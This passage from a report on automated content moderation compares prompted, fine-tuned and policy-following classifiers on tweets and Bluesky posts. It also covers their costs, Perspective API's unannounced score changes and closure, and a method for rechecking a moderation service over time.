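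A platform that fine-tunes a model on its own moderators' decisions benefits when the model learns their conventions, because those are the rules the platform wants to apply. If it instead downloads a model fine-tuned on X-Sensitive, part of the measured advantage may disappear, because its moderators will label some posts differently from the dataset's annotators.

Fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem of low prevalence either. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B had precision and recall of about 86% on X-Sensitive. With the same error rates on a platform where only 5% of posts were sensitive, its precision would be about 24%, or somewhat higher if the harmless posts there were easier to classify.

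### Newer general models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models need less adaptation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an F1 of 84 on X-Sensitive without any training on the dataset, within two points of the best fine-tuned model from the original study. The comparison is approximate because Zhang and colleagues included the validation tweets in their evaluation as well as the test tweets.

A model with a high overall score can still fail to follow some instructions. The same study tested models on pairs of criteria that called for different answers to the same text. The models often gave the same answer for both, particularly when one criterion concerned harmful intent and the other concerned practical instructions for causing harm. An operator who writes separate rules for two kinds of post should test each rule separately.

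Majumdar and colleagues used their Bluesky posts to test how detailed the instructions should be. They started with 242 words of label definitions, then added the principles behind Bluesky's policy and detailed rules with exceptions, for a total of about 3,000 words. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more than people did. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%.

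The table gives F1 on 1,000 random posts for models with the full policy. Gemma 4 is an open model from Google that customers can run themselves.

| System | F1 on random posts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 60 |
| Gemma 4 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 22 |

Only about 24 of these posts were unsafe, so the exact order is uncertain. Gemini and Gemma each found 16 of them, and Gemini scored higher because it raised about 13 false alarms, compared with Gemma's 22. All three models clearly found more unsafe posts than Bluesky's system. Gemini also reached an F1 of 83 on 1,000 posts that resembled moderated ones but that Bluesky had not labeled. About a third of those posts were unsafe.

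The team then replaced the written rules with past decisions, using ten example posts for each label. Gemini did equally well, with an F1 of 59, but processing the examples made each decision about three times as expensive. Typical examples of each label worked best. When the team instead picked the past posts most similar to the one under review, the models flagged too many posts, often as rude.

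Small trained models can still nearly match large general ones at a narrow task. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained a 184-million-parameter model on synthetic hate speech, which avoided the need for hateful posts written by people. The model averaged an F1 of 77.5 on four hate speech benchmarks, 1.1 points below Anthropic's large model Claude Opus 4.6. The best large open model in the comparison, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 81.1. Hate speech has had years of research and many public datasets, so a small model may do less well on content about drugs or self-harm.

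### Classifiers that follow a written policy

Prompting a large general model for every post can be slow and expensive, so several developers have built smaller models that check whether a post breaks a written policy. Such a model could add the drug category that Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint lack. An operator might write, "Flag posts that sell, seek or glorify illegal drugs. Do not flag news, recovery stories or passing mentions."

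The difficulty is making the model follow the policy it receives instead of a general idea of harm. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on policies that contradict one another. For each subject, such as hate speech, they wrote versions ranging from very permissive to very strict, so the same post violated one policy and was allowed under another. The model could classify the post correctly under both policies only by reading them.

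This works only if the policies are clear. To find unclear wording, the team had a language model paraphrase each policy and an automated system label the same posts under both versions. Where the labels differed, people read the posts, corrected the labels and revised the policy. They repeated this until the labels from the two versions agreed with an F1 above 90. A moderation team could use the same procedure to check its own rules before giving them to any model.

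The table gives F1 for CoPE, GPT-4o and two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, the team's own set | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech, public benchmark | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxic speech, own set | 90 | 75 | not reported | not reported |
| Sexual content, own set | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm, own set | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
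| Harassment, own set | 73 | 30 | not reported | 52 |

CoPE has the highest score or ties for it in every row, but the evidence is weaker than these scores suggest. Five of the six tests use the team's own policies and labels, made in the same way as the training data. On the only public benchmark, all four models score within two points of one another. The paper lists drug sales as one of its seven subjects but reports no score for it, and the team tested only English text.

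CoPE performed worst on harassment. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the data was inconsistent or harassment is inherently hard to classify. On X-Sensitive, the fine-tuned models also did poorly with attacks on people, and the dataset's annotators could not agree on how to separate hate speech from other attacks. When people interpret a policy differently, a model has no definite rule to follow.

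In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reason step by step about the policy before answering. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives their accuracy on an internal test as 46.3% and 43.6%. These scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies, because each text came with several policies and an answer counted as correct only if the model was right about all of them. With five policies, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 43.2% in its reasoning mode.

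Both versions reached an F1 of 82.9 on the test texts that OpenAI released with its 2022 moderation study, and about 79 to 80 on ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot. None of these tests used social media posts. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can do better, especially on more complex risks.

The most discouraging results come from Bluesky. Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral, a 2026 safety model designed to accept different policies, with Bluesky's full policy. It flagged 34% of random posts, and only 7% of its flags were correct. Its F1 was 13, while the general Mistral model it was built from scored 35.

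Llama Guard 4 did little better. Its F1 on random posts was 14 with its own categories and 24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it is based on reached 44. In both cases, safety training made the model worse at moderating ordinary posts. Developers train such models largely on chatbot prompts and answers, in which harmful examples are much more common than in a social media feed. Shieldstral did nearly as well as the general Mistral model on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, so a test on those posts alone would not have revealed how poorly it did on random posts.

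### What adaptation costs

Labels for fine-tuning usually cost more than the computing. Antypas and colleagues paid annotators about $12 an hour. If three people each spent a minute on every one of the 8,000 tweets, the labels cost about $4,800. Training all three models cost much less, taking an estimated 112 hours on a consumer graphics card.

Training can be faster still. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) adapted a model already trained on tweets by training only 1.9 million added parameters and leaving the other 134 million unchanged. This took about two hours on one modest graphics card, and the adapted model reached 94% of the best large language model's performance. But the training set had 530,000 examples, which few platforms could afford to label themselves.

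*Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a study from Walmart, compared the costs directly on about 10,000 survey answers. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model reached an F1 of 96 and cost about $11,000, mostly for annotation. GPT-3.5 reached 79 with or without examples and cost $16 to $44. Once trained, RoBERTa classified the answers in 12 minutes, while GPT-3.5 took more than five hours. GPT-3.5 is very old and survey answers are not tweets, so the accuracy gap is weak evidence about current models. The cost difference is more lasting, because an operator pays for labels once but pays for prompts with every post.

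Majumdar and colleagues paid about $49 to run Gemini 3.5 with Bluesky's full policy on 4,000 posts, or 1.2 cents each. At that price, $4,800 would pay for about 400,000 posts, or 40 days of posts on a site with 10,000 a day. Text-only posts should cost less, since many of the Bluesky posts contained images. When the policy changes, the operator can edit a prompted model's instructions, but a fine-tuned model may need new labels and new training.

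Running an open model avoids the charge per post. Gemma 4 processed 49 posts a minute with the full policy, or about 70,000 a day. CoPE takes less than a fifth of a second per post on a data-centre graphics card, or over 400,000 posts a day even one at a time. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a 16 GB card, according to TechInformed, but its step-by-step reasoning makes it slower. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it to developers who can accept slower answers and who either have too few examples to train a classifier or have a subject too subtle for a small one.

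OpenAI reduces the cost of its own reasoning model by using small, fast classifiers to select the content it examines. A customer could use an unadapted service in the same way. If the service passed on the highest-scoring tenth of 10,000 daily posts, Gemini would cost about $12 a day instead of $122. But the larger model would never receive the posts that the service scored low. Neither Perspective nor OpenAI's endpoint could select drug posts, so for those the customer would need a word list or have to send every post to the larger model.

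## Do the scores stay the same over time and between services?

Scores from a moderation service can change without warning, and a threshold chosen for one service usually doesn't suit another. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to one version of a model on one date. Two of the X-Sensitive results will soon be impossible to reproduce. Perspective API, which had an F1 of 89.0 for profanity, closes on 31 December 2026, and OpenAI has already shut down the model that almost certainly produced the F1 of 46.3 for self-harm.

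### Perspective's unannounced changes

*RealToxicityPrompts*, the 2020 study of toxic output from language models, published Perspective scores for about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into an opening, called a prompt, and a continuation. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same texts with Perspective for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023).

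| Measure | Published in 2020 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences that scored 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Full sentences that scored below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |

About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% fall in toxic prompts, although the counts in the table give 46%. A platform that tracked toxicity with a threshold of 0.5 would have recorded a fall of almost half for the same text.

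Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The score for a sentence with the word "assloads" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. Some of these changes probably come from Jigsaw's 2022 model, which reads raw bytes and should handle unusual words better.

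Scores on ordinary posts probably fell less. The 2020 team used Perspective's scores to select 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, so the top quarter included many harmless sentences that the old model had overrated. Any model with different weaknesses would score those sentences lower.

The other attributes changed too, including the one with the best result on X-Sensitive. Pozzobon and colleagues measured how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.19 for threat, 0.10 for toxicity and 0.09 for profanity.

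Perspective's scores for the same text changed within months. HELM, a public comparison of language models launched in November 2022, used Perspective to score the models' output. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored that output in April 2023, the share of toxic text changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model went from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Scores for the most recently added models stayed the same, so the changes are unlikely to be random variation between requests.

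No single correction factor would have fixed the old scores, because some systems' scores changed more than others'. Mixing scores from different dates also caused errors. Rescoring the output but keeping the 2020 labels for the prompts made language models look less toxic than rescoring both.

Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all. Customers also couldn't request an earlier version. Readers therefore can't match most published results for Perspective to a particular model, and the test date is the best available substitute for a version number.

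The model's accuracy would change even if the model were never updated, because people invent new slurs and coded terms. Hartmann and colleagues accept that these changes in language justified retraining Perspective, but they object that Jigsaw did it without version numbers or a full record of what it changed.

### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind and because its mission has shifted to new challenges. It mentions that other tools exist but offers no direct help with migration. It stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits after February 2026, so only existing users can run tests before the service closes.

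Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective scores for 5,897,618 texts from 77 datasets. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026. For each text, the archive has an identifier, scores for the six production attributes and the time of the request, but not the text itself. Users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available.

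The archive allows several kinds of work after the closure:

- Researchers can apply any threshold to the scores and compare the resulting flags with a dataset's human labels.
- Developers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective.
- Anyone can check whether old errors persisted. The archive includes HateCheck, on which the 2020 version of Perspective wrongly flagged most reclaimed slurs.

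The archive can't provide scores for new posts or recover the scores of earlier versions. It also can't support new word-swap tests, which require scores for sentences nobody has sent before. Because Perspective's version was never disclosed, the archive may contain scores from more than one model. Two German-language datasets appear twice with separately collected scores, and comparing them gives a small check on this.

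X-Sensitive is not among the 77 datasets. The archive also lacks the experimental attributes, including the two that Antypas and colleagues used for sexual content and spam. Unless that team kept its raw scores, anyone who wants to resolve the contradiction in Perspective's published results has to rerun the test before the end of December.

### OpenAI's "latest" and dated models

A developer can request OpenAI's moderation model by a general name, omni-moderation-latest, or by a dated one. If the developer uses the general name, OpenAI can replace the model without any change to the developer's software. OpenAI says it plans to upgrade the model continuously, so policies that rely on its scores may need recalibration.

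OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists both this changeable name and a dated version meant to keep behaviour consistent, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering only the changeable name.

| Name in the request | What it refers to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation-latest | The 2024 model, until OpenAI replaces it | Available |
| omni-moderation-2024-09-26 | The 2024 model only | Available |
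| text-moderation-latest, text-moderation-stable, text-moderation-007 | The previous generation | Shut down on 27 October 2025 |

Both available names pointed to the same model when OpenAI published that list, so choosing the dated name makes no difference at first. It prevents the model from changing without notice later, but only while OpenAI keeps that version running. OpenAI gave customers six months' notice before shutting down the previous generation, according to its *Deprecations* page.

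The 2024 moderation model is not on the list of upcoming shutdowns that OpenAI published in November 2026. OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, and the remaining GPT-4o versions on that list shut down on 14 January 2027, but the moderation model won't necessarily shut down with them. Customers' software can check for a "shutdown_date" in OpenAI's list of models.

Future upgrades may cause less disruption than past ones. OpenAI promised in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". No later dated version has appeared, so the promise is untested.

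### Can one service replace another?

Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint tend to give high scores to the same tweets, but they don't agree closely enough to be interchangeable. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) scored 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of American users with both services and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier.

| System | Average score | Correlation with Perspective's toxicity score |
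|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.19 | 1 |
| Detoxify | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI, highest category score | 0.12 | 0.72 |

A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight line can predict from the other. That share is 72% for Detoxify and 52% for OpenAI.

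Detoxify's makers trained it on data that Jigsaw released, so it probably shares some errors with Jigsaw's own system, such as overrating friendly swearing. OpenAI's correlation is lower partly because Habibi and colleagues used the highest of all its category scores, so a tweet about a bombing could score high for violence without being toxic. Comparing only toxicity and harassment scores might show closer agreement.

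Even if two services' scores are perfectly correlated, the same threshold may not work for both. Suppose a new service always returns 0.6 times the old service's score. The correlation is 1, but a threshold of 0.8 on the old service corresponds to 0.48 on the new one. A customer who kept 0.8 would never flag anything, because the new service's highest possible score is 0.6.

One partial solution is to match the share of posts flagged. Perspective gave about 3% of the political tweets a toxicity score above 0.8. A customer could choose the OpenAI threshold that also flags 3%, which would keep the moderators' workload the same. But the services could still flag different tweets. The correlation covers all 5 million tweets, most of them harmless, so it is weak evidence that the services agree on the few that score highest.

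In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint, on identical content. They found that the choice of system largely determines what is classified as hate speech. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the inconsistencies were especially large for certain demographic groups. Changing services could therefore change which communities a platform protects, even if the total number of flags stays the same.

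The choice of service may matter less for research on broad patterns. Habibi and colleagues' main finding was that removing toxic tweets changes the mix of topics people discuss, and it held with all three systems.

### What changes in a switch from Perspective to OpenAI

A switch also changes which categories the customer can score. The table matches Perspective's main attributes to OpenAI's closest categories.

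| Perspective | OpenAI | Likely effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | None | The customer needs a word list or another service |
| Toxicity, severe toxicity, insult | harassment | Rude posts that harass nobody may no longer be flagged |
| Identity attack | hate | A fairly close match |
| Threat | harassment/threatening, hate/threatening | Threats are split between two categories |
| Sexually explicit | sexual | Jokes and health questions mostly fall outside the definition |
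| Spam, flirtation | None | The customer loses both scores |
| None | self-harm, illicit, violence and their subcategories; sexual/minors | The customer gains these scores |

A forum that relied on Perspective to remove swearing would lose that function. Forums would gain a self-harm score for finding people at risk, but its accuracy on tweets is uncertain.

Downloading an open model such as Detoxify avoids unannounced updates and closures, because the customer keeps a copy. But Detoxify covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and it has no categories for drugs or self-harm.

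### How to recheck a service

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that public comparisons such as HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores change, the older results need rescoring too. The same idea works for a platform:

1. Label a sample of the platform's own posts, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, and keep the texts and labels unchanged. A few hundred posts are enough to start, with extra examples of rare categories.
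2. Send the sample to the service twice on the same day. Any difference between the two runs shows how much scores vary without an update.
3. Save every score, along with the date, the model name, the requested categories and the thresholds. Flags alone would hide a score that fell from 0.95 to 0.55.
4. Calculate precision and recall separately for each category.
5. Repeat the test every month and after any announced upgrade. If scores change by more than they did between the same-day runs, choose the thresholds again.
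6. Label some recent posts every few months and report their results separately. A drop in accuracy on new posts but not on the fixed sample suggests that users' language has changed.

The fourth step matters because an overall figure can stay almost the same while the service gets much worse in one category. Suppose a sample contains 100 harassment posts and 20 self-harm posts. In January, the service finds 80 of the harassment posts and 16 of the self-harm posts, so recall is 80% in both categories. In June, it finds 84 and 11. Overall recall has fallen only from 80% to 79%, but recall for self-harm has fallen to 55%.

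Detecting an update takes far fewer posts than measuring its effect on accuracy. Scores for about one in ten *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts crossed the 0.5 threshold between 2020 and 2023. If an update changed the flag on one in ten of a platform's posts, a random sample of 50 posts would have a 99% chance of including at least one changed flag (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

Perspective's remaining users should run their sample through the service before 31 December and save the scores. They can then test any replacement on the same posts, even after Perspective has closed.
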